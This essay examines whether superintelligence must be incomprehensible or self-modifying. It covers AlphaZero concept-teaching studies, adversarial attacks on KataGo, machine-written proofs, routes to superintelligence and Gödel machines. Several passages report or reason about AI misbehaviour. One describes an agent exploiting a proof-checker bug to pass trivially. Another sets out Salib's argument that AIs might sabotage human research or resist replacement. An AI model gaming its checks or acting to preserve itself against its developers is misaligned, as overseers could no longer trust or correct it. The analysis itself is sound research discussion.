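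The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared how well each set of activations could reconstruct each concept's direction. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games did better every time, which removed another 27.1%. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%. This is a reasonable measure, but it depends on what people play, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use would look new.

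Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without any explanation in words or any label showing which puzzles illustrated the same concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

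| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the ideas involves a bishop move that looks like a waste of time. White attacks with the bishop, Black drives it away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance, however, has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade beginners learn never to make, and still come out ahead. If Black's pawn had not moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

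The results suggest that AlphaZero has ideas that the best human players lacked, and that those players could learn some of them from a handful of examples. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn habits about which considerations matter in which positions, while AlphaZero forms its own and so combines considerations more freely. If that's right, AlphaZero's originality comes from how it combines familiar things, which is a fairly mild difference from how people play.

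The evidence is thin, though, as the researchers acknowledge. Only four grandmasters took part, and all of them saw the solutions, so there was no comparison group. They may have learned only that the right answer would probably look strange. The statistics also look too favourable. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a reported standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts once, changes like these can't have a standard error much below 0.3. A real improvement is still likely, but it is less certain than the paper implies.

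The study also excluded every idea its student network couldn't learn, which is a bigger problem for judging whether superhuman ideas are comprehensible. It can show that some of them are teachable, but not that all of them are. Passing the filter also doesn't show that a person could learn an idea, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. They called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", and they could follow the moves. But Schut and colleagues admit that even they can't easily say what the puzzles for one concept have in common for AlphaZero. A person can learn to use an idea without being able to state it, as native speakers do with grammar. The experiment measured only whether the grandmasters picked up a skill, which doesn't show that the idea had been explained to them.

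### What happened to professional Go

Go gives a much larger sample. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chances of winning, compared with the program's preferred moves. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

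This is good evidence that people can improve by following a superhuman player's example, even though these programs give win probabilities and lines of play rather than reasons. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from understanding. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they are good, and a study that uses a program's evaluations to grade players will reward that. The finding about new moves suggests that players did more than stick to tradition, but programs had presumably already played some of those moves.

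In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker didn't play Go well by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo reacts too late to save the ring, though a decent amateur would see the danger. People can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games this way, the *Financial Times* reported in 2023. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against.

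Training KataGo on the attack didn't remove the weakness. In a 2024 follow-up, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, one of which replaced the type of neural network that Go programs normally use. Newly trained attackers defeated all three.

The Go attacks are the clearest evidence here for a difference in workings. Any human who could play at KataGo's level would notice that a large group was about to die, because the method people use to judge whether groups are safe also works for groups that form a ring. KataGo's method apparently doesn't, though its results in normal games are better than any person's. The attacks don't support a difference in comprehensibility, since people understood the weakness well enough to exploit it themselves once the attacker had found it. The result also fits the view that AI is strange rather than simply more intelligent, though one could reply that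 a program with such a weakness isn't a good model of a superintelligence.

### Whether networks and brains converge

If minds that are good at the same thing always developed similar internal representations, a superintelligence's concepts would probably overlap heavily with ours. There is some evidence that they do. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared neural networks with neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects. The networks had learned only to name objects in pictures, but their activations predicted how the neurons would fire, and the networks that named objects better also made better predictions.

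In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that this is part of a general trend. They think capable networks converge on one way of representing things because they are all modelling the same world. They tested this by comparing which items two networks represent as most alike. Better language models matched vision models more closely, although the language models were trained only on text and the vision models only on images. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

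The trend may not continue beyond human ability. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that, as networks became very accurate at classifying images, they became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex. So the similarity that Yamins found may hold only up to a certain level of accuracy. But when Linsley's team also trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that people rely on, the networks predicted the neurons' activity better without losing accuracy at classification, so the divergence wasn't inevitable.

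None of this settles much about comprehensibility, because two systems can represent a scene very differently and still explain their conclusions to each other. A sighted person and someone blind from birth must represent a room differently, for example, but either can tell the other where the door is.

### Mathematics that machines wrote

In mathematics, unlike chess, a result comes with reasons that anyone can inspect. Genewein and colleagues list several machine-made results from 2026 besides the candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's systems produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow, for a fluid acted on by an outside force, can break down after a finite time. Another proposed proof, written in Lean, concerns the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which would limit how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

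People have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others. The Next Web's October 2026 article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts with a warning that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Expert referees often need months to check one long proof, so for some time most of the manuscripts will have been checked only by Lean or not at all.

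A proof that passes in Lean is almost certainly valid, but people still have to check that the statement it proves matches the original conjecture. Someone must translate the conjecture into Lean's language, and a small slip in a definition can make a hard problem easy. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Reading a statement is much less work than reading its proof, so people can usually check the statement even when the proof is beyond them.

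An early case, from January 2026, shows that people can come to understand a proof after a machine finds it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, together produced a Lean proof that settled problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to determine when one product of factorials divides another. Nat Sothanaphan then translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematical prose that any number theorist can follow. The proof depends on a nineteenth-century theorem about the carries that occur when one adds numbers column by column.

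Some machine proofs are too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Using a computer, they showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825 or any longer range. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a person reading it aloud day and night would need roughly a quarter of a million years. Yet it is a long list of cases in which each step is elementary logic, and nobody thinks it contains a deep idea that people are missing.

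A fairly short machine proof would support a difference in comprehensibility if experts had studied it for years and could verify it line by line, but no one could explain why it worked. No result from 2026 is known to be like that, though most are too recent to tell. The deflationary claim that every real result can be explained has held up so far, but it hasn't been severely tested.

### The abstraction barrier

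Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, doubts that today's main kind of AI can form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call his hypothesis the "abstraction barrier". Language models learn mostly from text, and the people who wrote it had already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. In Lerchner's view, a model can recombine those concepts extremely well but can't add new ones.

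The report illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but the only science in it predated Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, the rapid rise in AI test scores may show mastery of what humans already know and give little evidence of how far AI will go beyond it.

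The hypothesis matters for the first claim because, if it is true, one kind of superintelligence would be much less strange. A system behind the barrier could still be superhuman through speed, memory and numbers, but all its concepts would be human ones. It would differ from us in practice, and perhaps in how it worked, but people could in principle understand everything it said.

The thought experiment is less convincing than it seems, because no human in 1650 could have derived general relativity from the books of the day either. Getting there took more than two and a half centuries, in which people built better telescopes, measured the speed of light, and noticed that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. A model that has only old books lacks those observations as well as the concepts. A fairer test would give it the observations, or let it request experiments, and allow it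 as much thinking time as all the scientists in between had.

People have started to build models that could be used in such a test. In 2025, researchers led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models each trained from scratch on texts from before a cutoff date, the earliest being 1913. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether a model that knew only what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be powerful evidence against the barrier, provided that no later knowledge had slipped in through a modern editor's footnotes. Failure would be much weaker evidence for it, because a model the size of Ranke-4B can't do research-level physics even with modern textbooks. Ranke-4B has four billion weights and learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas leading models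 learn from many trillions. Too little text survives from before Newton to run the original experiment at full size.

AlphaZero formed concepts without learning from any human games, including some that grandmasters found new. It appears to be a direct counterexample to the hypothesis, but not to the modest version, which concerns only systems that learn mainly from human text. It also supports the remedy that Genewein and colleagues suggest, which is to let systems learn by acting and seeing what happens. Developers already train language models partly in this way, so the barrier may be weakening.

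Lerchner's own, more ambitious argument is that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. This would apply to AlphaZero too, but chess can't refute it, because programmers gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules as ready-made symbols, so it never had to make that connection. Lerchner would still need to explain why a machine with cameras and instruments couldn't learn useful categories from raw data. Refusing to call those categories "concepts" wouldn't be enough, because if they led to new and accurate predictions, they would do what we value concepts for.

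The 2026 mathematics doesn't settle the question either. Proving a conjecture that a human stated, in terms humans defined, may take great ingenuity but no new basic concept. Better evidence would be a definition that a machine introduced and mathematicians then adopted because it made other problems easier.

### Why board games may be a poor guide

Chess and Go have exact rules, no hidden information and clear results, and a program can play millions of practice games. These conditions favour machines, so superhuman play doesn't imply that similar methods would produce superhuman performance in biology or diplomacy. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750, which would place it among the best human players, but it falls towards amateur level even in Chess960, which changes only where the pieces start.

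The same conditions make the machine's ideas easier to learn. A grandmaster and AlphaZero play on the same 64 squares, so AlphaZero can show a plan by playing it out. The grandmasters in Schut's study had also spent their lives on chess and were probably already close to understanding the ideas they had to learn. If a machine had an idea about economics that depended on patterns in a billion transactions, it would have no equivalent of a chessboard on which to show it, and perhaps no human expert would know enough to learn from an example.

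AlphaZero, however, is a very poor teacher. It has no language and no information about its pupils, and researchers had to extract its ideas from its activations. The grandmasters still nearly doubled their score after looking at a dozen or so solved puzzles, with nobody to answer their questions. A superintelligence that could talk might also find analogies, notice where a student had gone wrong and try again.

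## Arguments that a superintelligence must modify itself, and the routes that do without

AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess without changing its own code or learning rule. Its weights changed, but only through a training procedure that DeepMind's programmers had written in advance. People who think that a superintelligence must modify itself can answer that chess is one narrow skill, and that being far better than humans at nearly everything would take more than a fixed procedure can provide. That answer needs an argument, which the writers who made self-improvement famous mostly didn't give, because they were more interested in how likely a self-improving machine was and how fast it would improve.

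### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably with a very large artificial neural network, and the explosion to follow. The machine doesn't have to modify itself, since it could design a successor and remain unchanged.

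Around 2000, Yudkowsky moved self-modification to the start of the process when he began writing about "seed AI", a program designed to understand, rewrite and improve itself. He thought developers would only have to write a program much simpler than a superintelligence, which could then grow into one. This is a claim about the easiest route to superintelligence. In a 2008 paper he compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing once each event triggers more than one further event on average. But the same paper gives another reason to expect a sudden leap in AI, which is that human ancestors made one without redesigning their brains.

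Bostrom's 2014 book lists several paths to superintelligence, including software copies of human brains, biological enhancement and better-organised groups of people, and seed AI belongs to only one of them. He uses self-improvement mainly to explain speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant, steady human effort produces steady progress. If the system supplies most of the effort, and supplies more as it gets better, progress becomes exponential. A system that contributes nothing to its own improvement still improves as long as people keep working on it, but more slowly.

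None of the three argued that self-modification is strictly necessary, but there are at least three arguments that it is. They fail for different reasons.

### Whether people are clever enough

One argument is that a superintelligence would be too complicated for people to design. People could build only a weaker system, which would then have to modify itself to become superintelligent.

Some versions of the argument rely on the principle that nothing can design anything cleverer than itself. That principle can't support the argument, because it would rule out self-improvement too. It is also false. Evolution produced human minds without having any intelligence, and the programmers who built AlphaZero would lose to it every time. They could write a procedure to find weights that played good chess without knowing what those weights would be.

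A better version of the argument concerns the amount of research needed. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research gets harder in the same way, people may run out of researchers or money long before they reach superintelligence. Artificial researchers could fill the gap. A developer could perhaps get 20 times as many of them within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, whereas training a human researcher takes years.

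This makes it quite plausible that people will need help from AI, but an AI can help without changing itself. It could design chips, write the training code for a new model and check the results, all with frozen weights and an untouched scaffold. A chain of ten models, each designing the next, could end in a superintelligence even if none of the ten ever altered itself. So the argument supports, at most, a need for AIs to design their successors. Even that may be necessary only in practice, since people might be able to build a superintelligence without AI if they had enough time.

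### Learning after training ends

Another argument is that a superintelligence will have to keep changing its own weights because it has to do well in virtually every domain, including sciences and professions that don't exist yet. A model with frozen weights stopped learning when its training ended, so on this argument it can never master a domain that appeared later.

The complaint about current models is fair. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods aren't enough even for AGI. Researchers are trying to add the missing capabilities, such as better working memory, the ability to take in far more text at once, and continual learning, in which a system keeps gaining skills from experience without losing old ones.

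A superintelligence may not have to change its weights to keep learning. Genewein and colleagues note that some people use "continual learning" broadly, to cover any stored material a system can reuse, such as notes, tools and proofs. A frozen model that can search a growing library of such material may get a long way into a new field.

The best reply is that notes aren't the same as practice. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, each time believing he had never tried it. A frozen model with a notebook is in roughly the opposite position, since it can record everything that happens but never becomes more fluent with practice. If some expertise comes only from practice, as a chess master's feel for a position seems to, the notebook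 won't be enough to acquire it.

Even then, the model could train a separate network on the new domain and consult it as a tool. That would change its scaffold but leave its own weights unchanged. This argument probably depends mainly on whether such an arrangement could match a system that learned everything in one network, which is an open question.

Even if the weights have to change, the code and the learning rule can stay the same. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on the Legg–Hutter measure, is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure together, not with a trained model. AIXI keeps revising its beliefs without changing its method. Similarly, ordinary training uses the same code to adjust the weights from the first example to the last.

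Whether this counts as the system modifying *itself* depends on what the system includes. If developers retrain a model every month on records of its work, they are modifying it. If the same training code runs automatically and we count the code as part of the system, the system is modifying its own weights. Experimenters have built systems that do this. It is a real form of self-modification, but much weaker than the redesign that the claim usually suggests, just as a person who learns Spanish changes the connections in her brain without redesigning it.

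Bostrom's definition also doesn't require a superintelligence to remain one. A model that was far better than people at nearly everything when its developers stopped updating it would be a superintelligence at that point, even if its knowledge slowly became outdated.

### Adaptivity by definition

The third argument is that self-modification is part of what superintelligence is. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, calls it "a necessary feature". Perrier's informal reason is that the things we recognise as intelligent tend to modify themselves to a high degree. The formal reason is that a superintelligence is supposed to be maximally adaptive, so it must be able to change every component it has, including those it uses to tell its own parts apart and to represent itself.

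The informal reason is a correlation with an obvious exception, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains.

The formal argument is true only by definition. If superintelligence means maximal adaptivity, and maximal adaptivity means that every part can be modified, then a superintelligence must be able to modify everything in itself. But Good and Bostrom, both of whom Perrier cites, define superintelligence by what a system can achieve. A system that outdid every scientist, lawyer and engineer alive but had one line of code it could never change would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not by Perrier's, and the difference would not help people who had to compete with it.

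One could drop the definition and claim instead that great ability requires maximal adaptivity. That would be a substantial claim, though AIXI, whose procedure is fixed, counts against it. AIXI is an imperfect counterexample because no computer could run it, but it shows that generality and a fixed core are compatible in principle. Anyone who thinks they are incompatible in real machines has to explain what about real machines makes them so.

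Adaptivity also differs from what Perrier calls strong self-modification, in which an update disturbs every part that the system distinguishes in itself. A system may be able to change any of its parts without changing all of them at once. Perrier accepts that several existing self-modifying programs still leave something fixed. The paper's main theorem is that, except in special cases, updates that disturb how a system tells its parts apart also disturb how it represents itself. Perrier concludes that strong self-modification may undermine a system's identity over time.

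### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

The simplest way to refute the claim that a superintelligence must modify itself is to find a route to superintelligence that doesn't require self-modification. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new methods, large collectives and recursive improvement. Several could operate at once. Their standard for superintelligence is higher than Bostrom's, so any route that leads to superintelligence by their standard also does by his.

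With scaling, developers continue to train larger models on more data with more computing power, and freeze each one when it is finished. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion.

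Nobody knows how much ability that would add. Performance has followed smooth curves as models grew, but it has sometimes departed from them. High-quality human text may run out within the decade, and it is unclear how well machine-made data can replace it. Genewein and colleagues also think the built-in assumptions that let a model learn from limited data can eventually hold it back. At that point more computing power stops helping, and someone has to invent a new approach.

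One route is for human researchers to invent new methods. Genewein and colleagues separate extensions of the present recipe, such as better memory, from real breaks with it, such as new architectures or chips that work more like neurons. Human researchers have made such inventions before, including the transformer, so this route doesn't require an AI to modify anything. It is the hardest route to forecast, because anyone who could describe the invention would already have made it. The new method might also be a form of continual learning, in which case the resulting system would change its own weights, even though its inventors hadn't needed self-modification to create it.

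The route through large collectives requires no improvement in the individual model. Suppose AI stops improving at about the level of one person while computing power keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of copies developers could run would grow about 25-fold each year. A laboratory running 1,000 copies could run about 600,000 two years later. The copies could communicate so fast that an AI chief executive could speak to every employee, and the organisation would need fewer layers of managers.

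Collectives may be suited to only some kinds of work. Human groups gain partly from working in parallel and partly from having members who know different things. A million copies of one model can work in parallel, but they may differ very little in what they know. Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination, and a false belief can spread from copy to copy. A collective that kept reorganising itself would be modifying itself in a sense, though people could instead choose its structure and keep it fixed.

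Nobody has followed any of these routes to superintelligence, and they all start from AGI. If AGI requires continual learning, the frozen copies that make up the collective can't be quite like today's models, and weight changes would be needed before the route began. So the routes are a good answer to the argument that people aren't clever enough, but a less complete one to the argument from learning.

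Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as something that could speed up the transition, perhaps dramatically, but not as a requirement. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence than to stop exactly at the human level. This forecast assumes no intelligence explosion.

### Design, data and cooperation

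Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into three kinds, and compare each with a way in which humans became more capable.

| Kind | What gets better | Human parallel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design ("genetic") | Code, architectures, training methods, chips | Genetic evolution | AI that helps to design the chips on which later AI will run |
| Data ("memetic") | Reusable products of past thinking, such as proofs, tools, notes and training examples | Culture | AlphaZero learning from its own games |
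| Cooperation ("cooperative") | Division of labour, which frees resources for more specialists | Specialised trades | No clear case yet, since today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel |

Human genes changed slowly, so most recent human progress came from culture and cooperation. Genewein and colleagues add that culture and cooperation are separate factors. Even with every physics book he needed, Einstein might not have found general relativity if he had spent his days farming. The balance between genetic change and these other factors may differ for AI, because a program can access its own "genes" quickly and in detail.

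Little of this requires a system to change itself. Design work usually goes into a successor. AlphaZero's games against itself changed only its weights. An AI that adds a useful proof to a shared library helps later models without changing its own weights or code. A group can reorganize how its members cooperate without changing any of them. So someone can believe that superintelligence will come only through recursive improvement and still deny that any single system will have to rewrite itself.

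The speed of such loops is very uncertain. In ordinary exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, but it could shrink if better AI made the next improvement come sooner. If the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. That is impossible in a finite world, so something would have to slow the process down.

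Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to slow the improvement loop, because chip factories take time to build and experiments take time to run. Evaluation is another limit, because the loop needs a reliable way to tell whether each new version is better, and nobody has a test of general ability that works well above the human level. With a poor test, the loop could stall or produce systems that are good mainly at exploiting the test's mistakes.

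### Turchin's mild superintelligence

Turchin (2018) argues in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that AI could reach at least "mild superintelligence" without recursion. He sorts possible improvements into hardware, learning, code and goals, with around 30 sublevels. He expects diminishing returns at each sublevel, but thinks gains at different sublevels could multiply. For example, 30 separate changes that each made a system 10% better would together produce about a 17-fold gain, even if none of them made the next one easier.

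Turchin still describes an AI that improves itself, in some cases by rewriting its own code, but his argument does not require the feedback loop. The multiplication would work equally well if human engineers made all 30 changes, so his reasoning gives some support to the broader view that self-modification is unnecessary too.

The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the gains are independent when they often won't be. A faster processor does little for a program that spends most of its time waiting for laboratory results. It is also unclear what would be 17 times greater, especially since Turchin himself warns that no single number captures intelligence.

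He also shows why even small improvements can require a lot of testing. He reports that a programmer has to play a new version of a chess program against the old one more than 10,000 times to confirm that it is 1% better. Even that seems low, because if there are no draws, 5,050 wins to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even split. Reaching two at the same rate of winning would take about 40,000 games. Testing a 1% improvement in scientific judgement would be much harder, whether people or the AI did the testing, because the results would be less clear than wins and losses at chess.

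### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Turchin lists three things a system needs before it can begin to improve itself: a model of itself, access to code that it understands, and the conclusion that its goals require improvement. Many writers assume a system would reach that conclusion, because greater ability is useful for almost any goal. The law professor Salib (2024) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear an improved version of itself.

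Suppose an AI that wants to make paper clips builds a more capable AI with a copy of its own goal. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the new AI is a stronger competitor. The first AI could avoid this by having both share one reward signal, or by retraining itself instead of building another system. Salib thinks neither would be safe, because a trained system often learns to value something that merely accompanied reward in training. For example, the first AI may have come to care about bending metal, while its improved version may find that casting clips is more efficient and come to care about casting. That would be a disaster for the first AI, however many clips the improved version made.

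He supports this with an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting useless keys before it opened the last chest.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. He expects recognition to come first, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk but very few can advance AI research, and he expects the ability to preserve goals to come last. He therefore argues that an AI at about the human level would refuse to improve itself further until it could preserve its goals. He predicts a plateau at that level, "at least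 if AIs have their way". He adds that AIs might cooperate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research to stop anyone from building a more capable AI.

Salib's comparison between people and AIs is a good one, and it corrects some carelessness in the usual account. But it also suggests a reply, since people recognise the danger and are building more capable AI anyway. He attributes this to competition, which AIs might avoid by coordinating, but they would have to do so while their developers kept competing.

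The risk to a system's goals also depends on the kind of change. Retraining could alter them, while a faster chip or a better search tool probably wouldn't. Salib grants that faster hardware carries relatively little risk, though he thinks even great speed might shift a system's priorities. An AI could also proceed in small steps, test each new version against the old one, and go back if its goals seemed to have changed. Turchin expects AIs to prefer such gradual changes. The tests might miss a change in goals, but a cautious AI could still accept some risk for a large enough gain.

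Salib points out that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he takes this as a reason for an AI to obstruct progress. It could equally be a reason to take part in that progress, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it within a year has little to lose by improving itself first or trying to pass its goals on to its successor.

Finally, the argument applies only to systems that try to protect goals of their own. Salib acknowledges this and says people might improve AI using narrower systems that have no awareness of their situation. A model that writes training code on request may have no view about whether the resulting system will share its values.

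Even if Salib is right, his argument concerns how likely self-improvement is, not whether superintelligence requires it. The same is true of the opposite view, that nearly every capable AI would want to improve itself. If AIs refused to improve themselves, people could still scale up models, invent new methods or run more copies, and developers don't need a model's consent to retrain it. Salib accepts that humans might build a superintelligence without help from AI.

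## What has been proved about programs that rewrite themselves

A program that rewrites itself cannot expand the range of what it could ever compute, but it may become faster. Several theorems deal with how much faster, and with what a system can determine about a change before making it.

### A fixed program can run a self-rewriting one

Here is a very small program that rewrites itself. The total starts at 0.

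1. Add 1 to the total.
2. Double the number in line 1.
3. If the total is less than 7, go back to line 1. Otherwise stop.

Line 1 is different on every pass:

| Pass | Line 1 at the start | Total after line 1 | Line 1 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 1 | 1 | Add 2 |
| 2 | Add 2 | 3 | Add 4 |
| 3 | Add 4 | 7 | Add 8 |

A program that never changes can do the same job by storing the number as data instead of as part of its code. The number, n, starts at 1, and the program repeats "add n to the total, then double n" until the total reaches 7.

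The same trick works for any self-rewriting program. An interpreter, like Turing's universal machine, carries out another program's stored instructions. When the stored program has a line that changes another line, the interpreter changes the stored text and carries on, and its own code stays as it was. The general argument is short:

1. What a self-rewriting program does next depends only on its current code, its data and its input.
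2. A fixed interpreter can store all of these as data and work out the next step.
3. So a fixed interpreter can carry out every step that the self-rewriting program would.

Conclusion: rewriting itself doesn't let a program compute anything that no fixed program can compute.

So self-modification can't produce a difference in reach if the fixed program has enough memory. A machine that built itself more memory could outgrow one that didn't, but people could also install the memory.

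Whether a system modifies itself depends partly on which layer we call the system. Using an interpreter doesn't remove the self-modification, because the stored program still rewrites itself while the interpreter stays the same. This is also true of every self-rewriting program on an ordinary computer, since the processor's circuits don't change when the program does.

The interpreter slows the stored program by a fixed factor. If it takes ten steps to carry out each step of the program, a day's work takes ten days. That could matter a great deal in a race, but it doesn't turn an efficient method into one that takes exponential time, and the stored program can still switch to better methods as it finds them. So an argument that a superintelligence must rewrite its own code has to be about what is practical to build and run.

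### Fixed programs that are nearly optimal

AIXI, the ideal agent that never changes its procedure, has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure. The measure also applies to agents that rewrite themselves, because they too take in observations and produce actions. By this standard, self-modification couldn't improve on AIXI.

The result doesn't apply directly to real machines. AIXI is incomputable, so none of the computable worlds it models includes AIXI itself. It therefore can't represent the possibility that someone might unplug it, or that a faster copy of it would be worth having. A real machine has to take both into account. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues that does treat the agent as part of its environment.

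AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, also described a computable version called AIXItl. Roughly, it does at least as well as any agent program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per decision, if a short enough proof shows that the program doesn't overestimate its own performance. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps per decision. If l is 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, it needs more than 10^301 steps.

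Hutter's other fixed program solves single problems, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes it. It starts with a program p* that solves the problem correctly but perhaps very slowly, and then shares its time among three jobs:

- It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for any that show that another program always gives the same answers as p* within a stated time limit.
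- It calculates those time limits for the input it has to deal with.
- It runs the program with the lowest limit it has found so far.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out the resulting bound. For any program p with such a proof, Hutter's program needs at most about

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps on an input x. Here t(x) is the proven time limit for p, while d and c are constants that depend on p but not on x. If the limit is quick to calculate, the fixed program is at most about five times slower than p on large enough inputs. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reports that Hutter can bring the 5 as close to 1 as he likes.

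The constant c can be enormous because it includes the time needed to find the proof. The number of possible proofs doubles with each extra bit, so a proof of only about 60 characters could take 2^500 steps to find. Schmidhuber remarks that constants larger than this make no sense within our universe. If c is 2^500 and p takes n² steps on an input of n symbols, the fixed program's running time would depend more on p than on c only for inputs longer than about 10^75 symbols, and the Earth has only about 10^50 atoms.

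Hutter's guarantee of "fastest" covers only programs whose correctness and speed can be proved. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one.

These results show that a fixed program can be extremely general or nearly as fast as possible. They have very little bearing on which machines anyone could build, because no one could run either program on a problem of any interest. Someone can accept all of these results and still think that self-modification is necessary in practice.

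### How a Gödel machine works

Hutter's program can find a better method of solving a problem, but it can't find a better way of searching for proofs, because its search code never changes. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, removes this restriction. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. They run side by side.
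2. Programmers give it axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, and whatever they know about its environment.
3. They also give it a utility function, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
4. The proof searcher tries out programs that produce proofs. It needs a proof that making a particular rewrite at some time t has more utility than carrying on without it.
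5. If it finds one before time t arrives, the machine makes the rewrite, and the new software takes over.

In symbols, the proof searcher looks for a rewrite for which it can prove

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps its present software, including the proof searcher, so the right-hand side counts every better rewrite it might find later. Suppose it finds a rewrite that would make it 10% faster but would also delete the proof searcher. If another hour of searching would probably double its speed, it won't be able to prove that switching now is better, so it keeps looking. Schmidhuber calls its rewrites "globally optimal" for this reason. He adds in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, that a rewrite can be globally optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher.

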